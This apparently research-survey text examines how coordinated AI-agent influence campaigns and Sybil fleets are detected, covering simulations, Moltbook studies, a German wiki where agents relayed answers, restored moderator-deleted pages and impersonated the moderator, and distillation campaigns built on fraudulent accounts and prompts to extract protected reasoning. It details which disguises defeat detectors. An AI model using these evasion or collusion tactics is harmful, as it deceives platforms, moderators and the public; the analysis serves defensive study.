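| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
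|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares from ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents given a list of their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents that planned together. One agent explained that it was re-sharing a post because several teammates had already done so. The agents also planned tactics that resembled those of real campaigns, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and agreeing on key phrases.

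The first column matters more for detection. When the campaigners knew only their goal, their posts were already 0.27 more alike than those of ordinary agents. Joint planning raised the similarity by only another 0.02. A common aim can therefore leave a measurable trace even if the agents never make contact. But ten real supporters who each told their own agent to promote the candidate would probably leave much the same trace.

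The experiment ran each version only three times, and campaigners made up a fifth of the population, a far higher share than on any large platform. It also measured coordination but did not test whether a detector could find it.

### TeleTwin: known campaigns in real data

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors using 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. The messages dated from March to August 2025, and the channels covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers inserted fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels into copies of this data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign.

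Each fake channel imitated the writing style of a real one. It published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and posted the campaign's message either once or four times a day. A language model wrote the cover posts and the reworded versions of the message. The percentages below give the probability that a random campaign channel ranked as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

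| What the detector matches | Best case | Weaker cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 100% | Paraphrases: 36 to 53% |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 100% | Posts without one: about chance |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Campaign posts within five minutes: 95 to 97% | Spread over six hours: 42 to 54% |
| Similar wording within six hours | Paraphrases that repeat unusual names: 86 to 93% | Vague rumours: 74 to 80%; only five channels: 63% |
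| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 100% | One vague post a day: 87 to 94% |

The first three detectors rely on traces left by simple scripts, and each failed once the campaign stopped leaving the trace that detector needed. The last detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so posts that mean the same thing get similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found campaigns that split their posts between the two languages as easily as campaigns that used only one.

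A result of 94 per cent sounds nearly as good as 100, but in practice it was far worse. To see why, let c be the number of matching posts between channels i and j, and n the number of original posts by each. The strength of the tie between them is

w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(n(i) · n(j))

and a channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. A channel in a loud campaign publishes 14 posts a day, four of them for the campaign. If each of those four matches one post on every other campaign channel, each tie is 4/14 and the score is 5 × 4/14, or about 1.43. With one campaign post a day, the score falls to 5 × 1/11, or about 0.45. Among the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured over a week in July, the median score was 0.14, but a tenth of them scored above 0.44. By this rough calculation, a quiet campaign ends up among the most repetitive tenth of honest channels.

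The experiment had a similar result. When the channels paraphrased a vague rumour once a day, the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious included one campaign channel on average. When each channel restated the rumour in its own borrowed voice, the average fell to 0.3. To catch eight of the ten channels in that second campaign, the detector also had to flag about 32 of the 195 real channels, which gave it a precision of 20 per cent.

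At that cutoff, the detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of Iran-aligned channels, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The wording detector, by contrast, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June war between Israel and Iran. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat one another were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

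The fake channels had only two weeks of history, while real operations often use older accounts and may adapt when a platform catches them. The test therefore shows how detectors handle particular disguises, but not how often they would catch a real operator.

### When everyone else is an agent too

In a second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with 100 agents, each imitating one real channel and all running on the same model. They kept the real posts of 20 official and state-media channels as a source of news. None of the five detectors worked. The one based on meaning, which had ranked loud campaigns perfectly in the real data, scored only 57 to 61 per cent.

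Part of the drop came from the campaign channels, which now published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. The innocent agents were a larger problem because they reacted to the same news in the same style. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times that of the real channels. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, the detector had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 innocent agents.

In runs where ordinary agents followed campaign channels, 10 to 15 of them also began to publish the rumours in their own words, which made them look like members of the campaign.

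The simulation used only one model, and agents with more varied models and instructions might write less alike. Still, a site where thousands of people each run an agent on one of a few popular models could have the same problem, and a detector trained on human posts would classify much of the site's membership as one campaign.

### The argument about malicious swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that human labour used to limit influence campaigns. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to remove that limit. The agents could coordinate without constant direction, find receptive communities, pass as people, test thousands of variations of a message and stay active for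 years. The most immediate harm they describe is false consensus. People judge how common a view is by how many apparently independent voices express it, so a swarm could use many fake identities to make a view seem widely held, as in a Sybil attack.

The simulations support parts of this. Orlando and colleagues' agents coordinated without direction, and the TeleTwin campaigns evaded detectors that look for copied text or synchronised posts. But a campaign that repeated its message four times a day was still easy to detect from the meaning of its posts.

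Posting less may also make a campaign less persuasive. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated debates in which 200 agents represented people and other agents, the campaigners, argued against the majority. With 80 campaigners, the share of the population against capitalism rose from 2 to 35 per cent, while the share against feminism hardly changed. In a debate about abortion, 5 or 20 campaigners had no detectable effect, and 80 campaigners who posted only every eighth round had little effect. An operator who slows down to avoid detection might therefore need more accounts for the same effect, much as the limits on Renren and Facebook forced operators to buy more accounts.

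Speed also matters for defenders. When He and colleagues removed the 80 campaigners after 30 of the 50 rounds, part of the shift in opinion remained. But the simulated people in this experiment were language models, and nobody has shown that humans would respond the same way.

### Campaigns in the field

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that used its model Claude and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest networks of false identities belonged to commercial firms.

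One account rewrote political news for about 70 fake local news sites in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The account sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, so a detector that looks for similar opinions could have missed the connection.

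Signs of shared control exposed the network. The operator had registered the sites from France within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment, and most of the commenting accounts were created in the same two months. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Although the operator had a model that could have varied every article, a detector from 2014 could have caught this pattern.

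A second operation, which Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Its operators used Claude to build the software that ran the accounts. The software gave each account a period of ordinary-looking activity before it joined the campaign. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

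The state-linked campaigns relied less on crowds of fake accounts. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Four other users produced material for Russian state media. Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to draft campaign plans and design false personas. Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

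The clearest case of state-linked agents adapting to a detector comes from espionage. A group with apparent ties to Russian intelligence had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Schroeder and colleagues predict this kind of continuous adaptation in influence campaigns, but Anthropic reports it only for malware.

The field evidence confirms that operators use language models to supply and manage large sets of fake accounts, but it does not show a swarm planning and running a political campaign by itself, as the agents in the simulations did. It overrepresents operations that made visible mistakes, because Anthropic can describe only those it caught. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether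 such campaigns change public opinion.

### The proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues' first proposal is that platforms scan continuously for unusual coordination, subject to independent audits. TeleTwin suggests that this would catch loud campaigns but would produce mostly false alarms for quiet ones. Those false alarms would be concentrated in particular political communities, so the audits would need to report errors for each community separately. The same errors would affect the proposed "AI shields", programs on a user's own device that label posts likely to come from a swarm. A false alarm that a platform's staff might have dismissed would then appear to users as a public accusation. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people will misidentify genuine users as bots and use such accusations to discredit them.

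They also want platforms to test their detectors against simulated swarms on simulated networks before elections. The second TeleTwin test is a reason not to do this, because its artificial background made even a good detector look useless. Inserting simulated campaigns into real data, as in the first test, avoids that problem.

The field cases better support two other proposals. One is to regulate the companies that sell manipulation, and both large fake networks above led back to such a company. The other is a UN-backed international observatory that would combine signals from platforms and model providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that threat activity rarely stays on one platform. X could see the accounts that promoted the fake news sites, while Anthropic could see that one customer was writing the articles. Anthropic's investigation in the Central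 African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers.

Proof that an account belongs to a human would make fake people harder to create, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people lack formal identification and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also suggest that companies disclose within 24 hours whether an account is human or automated. This would expose an agent posing as a Malaysian voter, but readers still would not know if 1,000 accounts correctly labelled as automated all worked for the same firm in Istanbul.

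## 2026: agent populations where one operator with many accounts is normal

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. People can read it, but they need an agent to take part, usually one built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language model on a schedule and lets it act. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site did not limit how fast people could register agents, so a simple loop could have added millions more. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, who called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

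Moltbook averaged 88 agents per owner. With 17,000 owners, at most 17,000 agents can have had an owner to themselves, so at least 98.9 per cent must have shared one. A rule that counts every identity with a shared owner as a Sybil, like the one in the paper on combinatorial exchanges, would label nearly every agent on the site a Sybil. But Moltbook allowed one person to control hundreds of agents, and registering them did not imply that they were independent. The deception begins when an owner uses them to pose as many independent participants. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, warns that an operator can have a fleet repeat a story until it passes for a consensus, and then deny owning the agents.

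Several research groups have since used the agents' public activity to estimate how many of them were independent. The estimates differ widely, mostly because the groups measured different things.

### Regular and irregular posting

An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook wakes every four hours or more, reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left to itself should therefore post at regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post will do so at odd times. For each agent, Li computed the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

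CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Gaps between posts of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1. Three gaps of a few minutes followed by one of 15 hours give a CoV well over 1. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. The test requires at least five posts, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents active in the first two weeks had that many. Of these, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as under human influence, with the rest in between.

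The cutoff for autonomy is stricter than it looks. Suppose an agent wakes exactly on time but finds something worth posting only with probability p on each visit. Its gaps then vary by chance, and

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, so the test would not class it as autonomous even if no one had intervened since it started. An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits.

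A bigger limitation for finding Sybils is that the measure doesn't show who owns an agent. It would label 500 agents that one person runs on timers as autonomous, and 500 agents prompted by 500 different people as human-influenced. A moderator who trusted regular posters and distrusted irregular ones would therefore clear the single operator's agents and flag the ones with separate owners.

Li had no set of agents known to be autonomous or prompted, so the main check on the method comes from an unplanned outage. The site was offline for about 44 hours from 31 January, and owners had to log their agents in again when it came back. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and takes this as a sign that people had brought them back. Elsewhere, Li attributes a surge of regular posters over the following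 days to scheduled agents needing no new setup. Both findings could be right, but the explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed its owner to log it in, the order of return shows how attentive the owners were and is little evidence of who was deciding what to post.

The method does help detect people posing as agents, a problem that earlier defences rarely had to consider. Wiz found that a person could post as an agent with a basic web request. Li traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including a lobster religion and claims of machine consciousness, to the first account to post about each. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, and none was clearly regular. Requiring proof that a distinct human was behind each account would not have exposed them.

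### Four accounts, twelve seconds apart

Li has better evidence of common control. Four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, 32 per cent of the comments in Li's first round of data. They posted almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

Such close timing is weaker evidence on Moltbook than among people. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that the median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds, so two unrelated agents watching for new posts could easily reach one at about the same time. But the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, which makes coincidence less likely. Unrelated owners would also have little reason to flood the site on the same day.

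Comparing the accounts' wording would not have flagged them, because each account's comments were more varied than an ordinary agent's, with an average similarity of 0.16 against 0.26. Li concedes that this could mean several operators, or one who varied the text on purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' data, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site, and all three posts promoted autonomy for agents, which is a further hint of coordination. The campaigns in earlier simulations also varied their text while keeping the same aim.

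Cruder campaigns are easy to spot. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the firm 10a Labs, describes two spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. The study also sorted 228,684 posts by content and classed 18 per cent as harmful, most of them manipulative. This classification did not depend on whether a person or an agent had written a post, or on how many accounts the writer had.

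### Two counts of puppets

Zhang and colleagues searched nine days of data on 27,270 agents for those with a common operator. They used four signals: identical text under different names, activity in mostly the same ten-minute periods, names that differ only by a number, and replies to one's own posts. At least one signal applied to 3,734 agents (13.7 per cent), and the researchers conclude that these agents were part of a coordinated campaign.

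They had no ownership data to check this against, and the signals support only a weaker claim. Of the 3,734 agents, 1,183 replied to their own posts, which shows nothing about any other account. Numbered names make a common origin obvious. The largest such group had 141 agents, each called "coalition_node_" plus a number, and an operator who wanted them to look unrelated would have picked other names.

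The largest case of identical text is ambiguous too. Agents using 136 names posted the same command for creating a crypto token 2,411 times. One operator could have done this to collect tokens, but the command has to follow a fixed format, so 136 separate people who wanted the token would also have posted the same text.

Small choices in a rule can also change the count. Li looked for shared names too, ignoring numbers and endings such as "bot" and "gpt". This grouped 6,823 agents, or 31 per cent of an early sample, more than twice the share that Zhang and colleagues found with all four of their signals. One of Li's groups contained 125 agents with names based on "Gpt", which many strangers might choose independently.

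Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, arrived at a far higher figure. They studied 174,458 agents that were active between January and March and flagged 115,232 of them, or 66.1 per cent, as "puppets", their term for coordinated inauthentic accounts. Here too, one signal out of four was enough:

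| Signal | Rule | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | Three or more posts in a row, each less than a second after the last | 98,504 |
| Repetition | Posts with a text similarity above 0.8, from one agent or a group | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Only the synchrony rule always compares different accounts. It flagged 27 agents, and each incident requires more than ten, so they formed at most two separate groups. The volume and burst rules apply to one account at a time, and the repetition rule also catches a single agent that repeats itself. These three rules mostly detect automation, which is expected of every account on this site.

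Some of the bursts may be duplicate submissions. Li discarded gaps of less than a second for this reason, while Lu and colleagues treated them as a sign of a puppet. Lu's team did remove duplicates by the same agent in the same thread and second, but a fault that published one post three times would have created three threads, so this filter would have missed the copies. The copies could then have triggered both the burst rule and the repetition rule, which might explain why 64,605 agents showed at least two signals but only 32 showed three.

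Lu and colleagues inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94 per cent to be correctly flagged. A reviewer can see from an account's posts that it repeats itself, but can rarely tell who owns it or what else that person owns. The 94 per cent is therefore better evidence of automation than of common control. Lu and colleagues could not estimate how many puppets they had missed, because no labelled set exists for Moltbook. The synchrony rule would have missed the four accounts that Li studied, because it needs at least eleven agents acting within five seconds.

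The difference between 13.7 and 66.1 per cent comes largely from the rules. Zhang and colleagues counted repeated text only if it appeared under different names. Lu and colleagues also counted agents that repeated themselves, and their burst rule alone flagged 56 per cent of the population. An agent also has more chances to break a rule at least once in three months of records than in nine days. Requiring two signals would have lowered Lu and colleagues' figure to 37.0 per cent, and requiring three would have lowered it to below 0.1 per cent.

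When Lu and colleagues removed every agent flagged by at least one signal, the average number of agents in a discussion fell from 9.9 to 5.5. They first interpreted the drop as a sign that puppets had inflated the site's apparent connections, but they acknowledge that puppets may have been the main source of what group discussion there was. If most of the flagged agents were simply automated, removing them also removed a large part of the legitimate population.

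### Owners and bursts in MoltGraph

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides a dataset for developing detectors of coordinated agents. The dataset covers 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments over 30 days, and includes the time of each action and regular snapshots of the posts the site was showing. It also lists the X accounts that owners used to claim their agents, so its ownership data can be compared with Wiz's figures.

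The X account of Moltbook's creator had 2,328 agents. The next largest had four, four others had two each, and the rest had one. Outside the creator's fleet, only 12 agents visibly shared an owner, although Wiz's figures imply that at least 98.9 per cent of registered agents shared one. One reason for the gap is that few registered agents ever became active. Li counted 55,932 active agents, less than 4 per cent of the 1.5 million registered.

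Another possible reason is that some owners used several X accounts. Li found 18,651 owner accounts, of which 31 per cent had no followers and another 7 per cent had names in a pattern typical of automatic registration. Many of these could belong to ordinary people who rarely use X. But phone verification for an X account costs about 10 cents, so an operator can cheaply give every agent a different apparent owner. Ownership records of this kind are therefore most complete for operators who aren't trying to hide which agents they run.

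Mukherjee and colleagues treat a post as having coordinated engagement if at least five agents comment or vote on it within ten minutes. They found 5,479 such posts, but only 2,375 after excluding accounts linked to the creator, which they say he used for maintenance and testing. If they are right about those accounts, one legitimate fleet took part in 57 per cent of the apparent coordination. There is some reason to doubt their explanation, because the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion all carried the creator's handle too, which would be unusual for maintenance accounts. The handle may not always identify the real owner.

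The dataset has no confirmed Sybils either. Its labels for suspicious posts combine bursts of activity with Moltbook's spam marks, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the site may have marked legitimate posts and missed some spam. A detector trained on these labels would reproduce Moltbook's spam filter, including its mistakes.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that posts with coordinated engagement drew about six times as much early engagement as similar posts from the same community. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because the burst of comments and votes that marks a post as coordinated also counts towards its engagement. Where agents comment within seconds, five of them commenting in ten minutes may only mean that the post was interesting. The researchers recommend treating coordination as a sign of risk that calls for human review, not as proof of bad intent.

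### The German wiki

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research began using a small German wiki as a message board. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) cites an investigation by the Nightingale Collective, which estimated that the agents posted 18,000 times in six weeks under more than 3,700 names. The agents passed one another answers to timed research questions. A volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting their pages by hand and restored the front page at least nine times.

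If the agents described themselves accurately and OpenAI had set their tasks, one operator was behind all 3,700 names. The public data are not enough to confirm this or rule it out, because they include partial internet addresses for only five agents. Unlike most coordinated fake accounts, the agents did little to hide their connection. They signed messages with names such as "CohortAgentB" and openly discussed their common task. The clearest deceit was an attempt to impersonate the moderator with a username containing a look-alike Cyrillic letter, which requires only one account.

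Murtuza used the wiki's edit history to test whether the agents coordinated. The test counts the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours. For example, if a page gets two edits by agent A and one each by B and C within 24 hours, the four edits form six pairs, and five of those involve different agents. The test then shuffles the agents' names at random across the edits 2,000 times and compares the actual count with the shuffled counts.

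In the first version, the program discarded every pair by a single agent before the test began. In the example, that would leave five pairs out of five. On the real data it left 2,286,667 out of 2,286,667, a share of 100 per cent that no shuffle could match. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, and that was the result. The test would have produced it whatever the agents had done, though it looked like strong evidence of coordination. Murtuza noticed the error only because the two counts were identical.

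The corrected test forms the pairs without using the names. The main version includes only agents with at least five edits and leaves out eight general pages, such as the front page, that nearly every agent visited. Including those pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and dominated the result. Of the pairs that remained, 88.6 per cent came from different agents, which was less than the shuffles produced (p about 0.001). The agents were therefore more likely than chance to follow their own edits, because they tended to make several changes to a page in a row. The direction was the same whether the test included every agent or only those with at least ten edits.

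The agents did cooperate and wrote about it openly in their edits, but a monitor that relied on edit timing would have missed it. Murtuza found relay messages and similar communication in 4,320 edits, or 31.6 per cent of the total. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used terms like "relay", "cohort" and "R3 timer". The records also link 53 agents to restoring pages that the moderator had deleted.

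None of this is direct evidence of who ran the agents. The test treats each name as a separate agent, although one agent could have used two names. We could not infer the number of operators even from a perfect count of agents. Separate customers could have given the same model the same kind of task, and their agents could have found the wiki and used it together.

### When agents share a model and a task

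Similarity is evidence of common control only if it is rare among strangers. In terms of odds,

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | same operator) / P(match | different operators)

Suppose one pair of accounts in 1,001 has a common operator, and such pairs post near-identical text half the time. If unrelated pairs do so once in a thousand cases, a match raises the odds of a common operator to 500 to 1,000, a probability of one third. Now suppose the unrelated owners all use the same model for the same job, and their accounts match a quarter of the time. A match then raises the odds only to 2 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The Sybil accounts are as similar to one another as before, but a match is weaker evidence because many unrelated accounts now match too.

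Moltbook's instruction file was such a common source. It suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and before the shutdown 17 per cent of posts mentioned "my human". It also set a minimum of four hours between visits, so agents that started at about the same time would tend to be active together, whoever owned them. The wiki's timed rounds of questions would have had a similar effect.

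A more careful comparison of the text does not remove the problem. A small example puts numbers on the theorem in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that reports alone do not reveal whether they are independent. Take a yes-or-no question with even odds and a report that is right with probability 0.7. A second report, equally reliable, gives the same answer. If it is a copy of the first, the probability that the answer is right stays at 0.7. If it is independent, the probability rises to

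0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

Someone who sees only the two reports has to choose one figure for both cases, and any choice will be wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them.

The paper also measures what happens when a system ignores this. A small language model estimated the revenue of 300 invented companies by adding up figures in memos, each of which was slightly wrong about the true total. The experiment pooled up to 32 estimates from the same memo as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. The range did so in 94.0 per cent of cases with one estimate but only 26.3 per cent with 32, because it had become much narrower while the memo's error remained. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, the range was reliable again, at 92.7 per cent.

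The model also tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo, with a correlation of 0.72 between its errors. By the paper's formula and estimates, 32 readings of one memo hold about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. The experiment used only one model, so it did not measure how much a mix of models would help.

In another part of the experiment, a program estimated from the wording how many sources were behind a set of four reports. Changing the wording without changing the evidence shifted its estimate by an average of 1.4 sources, while increasing the real number of sources from one to four shifted it by only 0.04. The wording was artificial and designed to separate style from evidence, so the program might do better on ordinary reports.

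These results concern the agents' evidence, not who owns the agents. One firm's four agents can produce independent reports by using different sources, while agents owned by four strangers can all summarise the same article. A reader deciding how far to trust the reports needs to know their sources, but a website that gives each customer a free allowance needs to know who owns the agents.

The theorem's logic still applies to ownership. If the same posts could have come from either one operator or several, analyzing the posts cannot determine which. The site would need other information, such as login or payment records.

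### What legitimate fleets do to precision

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1 per cent are Sybil identities. A detector flags 90 per cent of the Sybils and 0.1 per cent of all other accounts, so about 90 per cent of the accounts it flags are Sybils. Then legitimate fleets join, until they make up 20 per cent of all accounts. They behave enough like Sybils that the detector flags 60 per cent of them:

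| | Accounts before | Flagged before | Accounts after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Legitimate fleets | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Other accounts | 99,000 | 99 | 79,000 | 79 |
| Precision | | 900 / 999 = 90% | | 900 / 12,979 = 7% |

The detector catches as many Sybils as before and wrongly flags no more ordinary accounts. But it now flags about 13 innocent accounts for every Sybil, so banning every flagged account would mostly remove honest customers.

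The figures are invented but close to some real ones. The creator's agents made up about 20 per cent of all agents in MoltGraph. In the TeleTwin test where most accounts were agents, the detector also had to flag more than half of the innocent accounts to catch most of the campaign.

The detector would get back to even 50 per cent precision only if it flagged no more than about 4 per cent of fleet accounts while still catching 90 per cent of Sybils. Adding a second signal of the same kind would not be enough. Suppose the second signal also flags 90 per cent of Sybils and 60 per cent of fleet accounts, and the platform acts only on accounts that both signals flag. If the two signals err independently, the platform acts on 810 Sybils and 7,200 fleet accounts, and precision rises only to 10 per cent. Graph scores would be a poor second signal because a fleet whose agents deal mainly with one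 another looks like a Sybil region.

Disclosure would help more. If 95 per cent of fleet accounts named their operator and the detector skipped those accounts, only 600 fleet accounts would remain on the list, and precision would be 57 per cent. Sybil operators could not use this exemption honestly without revealing that their accounts belong to one party. But they could invent a different operator for each account, so the platform would also need to check that the named operators exist and are distinct.

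## 2026: what model providers and websites see across accounts

The researchers who studied Moltbook had only public posts and a partial list of owners. A model provider has much more data on each account, including prompts and replies, payment details, and metadata such as internet addresses and request times. The operator of a website that agents visit sees only the requests that reach the site, with the page requested, the time, the internet address, and the name given for the visitor's software. The operator may know which customer has logged in, but not what instructions an agent has or what it is doing elsewhere.

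### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

The largest known cases of Sybil identities at model providers involve distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

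Many of the requests were harmless on their own. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three companies therefore used proxy services, which open many accounts and resell the access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If a tenth of the requests in such a network serve distillation, a reviewer who opens any one account will find nine tenths ordinary work.

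The proxy service operates these accounts, and the AI companies are among its customers. A shared internet address can show that 500 accounts belong to the same service, but not which of their requests came from DeepSeek.

### The evidence that linked the accounts

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". It relied on internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Many honest customers would leave some of the same evidence:

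| Evidence | Campaign | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek | A firm that pays for its staff's accounts, or a reseller |
| Identical patterns and coordinated timing | DeepSeek | A large customer that spreads its work over many accounts |
| Huge numbers of similar prompts for a narrow skill | All three | A firm whose product uses one template for every user |
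| Nearly half the traffic moved to a new model within 24 hours | MiniMax | Any customer that wants the newest model |
| Timing that fitted the company's public product plans | MiniMax | A customer with a similar schedule |
| Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles | Moonshot | The same employees, working on their own projects |
| Metadata that led to particular researchers | DeepSeek | The same researchers, working on their own projects |

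The first four rows are coordination signals, which show common control at most. Anthropic thought DeepSeek's synchronised traffic looked like "load balancing", in which an operator spreads requests over many accounts to get more work done. Businesses with heavy traffic routinely do this. The employee metadata is much stronger evidence because it points to a particular company.

Unlike the outside researchers who studied Twitter and Moltbook, a provider also knows what each customer claimed when signing up. A legitimate reseller might use the same payment methods, addresses and prompts across thousands of accounts, but it would have an agreement with the provider in its own name. The proxy services used false identities and fake or stolen cards, which are evidence of deceit in a way that similarity between accounts is not.

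Whether an operator needs to lie depends partly on the provider's rules. The Taiwanese news article *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google lawfully serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A team at one of these subsidiaries could run a legitimate fleet at OpenAI, but would have to hide its employer to run the same agents at Anthropic.

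### Few requests from each account

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, the largest by Alibaba. OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its models that same month. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July and then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

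Many of these accounts did little, judging by the average number of requests per account. The first row is based on 台灣產經新聞網's description of a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | Up to 857 |
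| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The earlier example's review threshold of 50 requests a day would miss the average account in every row except Alibaba's busiest day. A lower threshold would not help much, because a developer with a coding agent can easily send more than 26 requests in a day.

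OpenAI could still find accounts that sent only two prompts a day because the prompts were so unusual. They were written to extract the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as the model's internal record of working through a task. Ordinary customers have little reason to attempt this, so similar extraction prompts from two accounts were much stronger evidence of coordination than similar data-analysis prompts would have been.

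But when accounts share a rare request, that is better evidence that they use the same method than that they have the same operator. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group could find it. OpenAI did not know whether all the activity was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot.

### When the traffic comes from real users

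Some of the traffic looked natural because real people had written it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude (the relayed requests in the table) and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Comparing the wording of these requests would have revealed little, because they came from people with many different aims. But the accounts that carried them belonged to one proxy network, and most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

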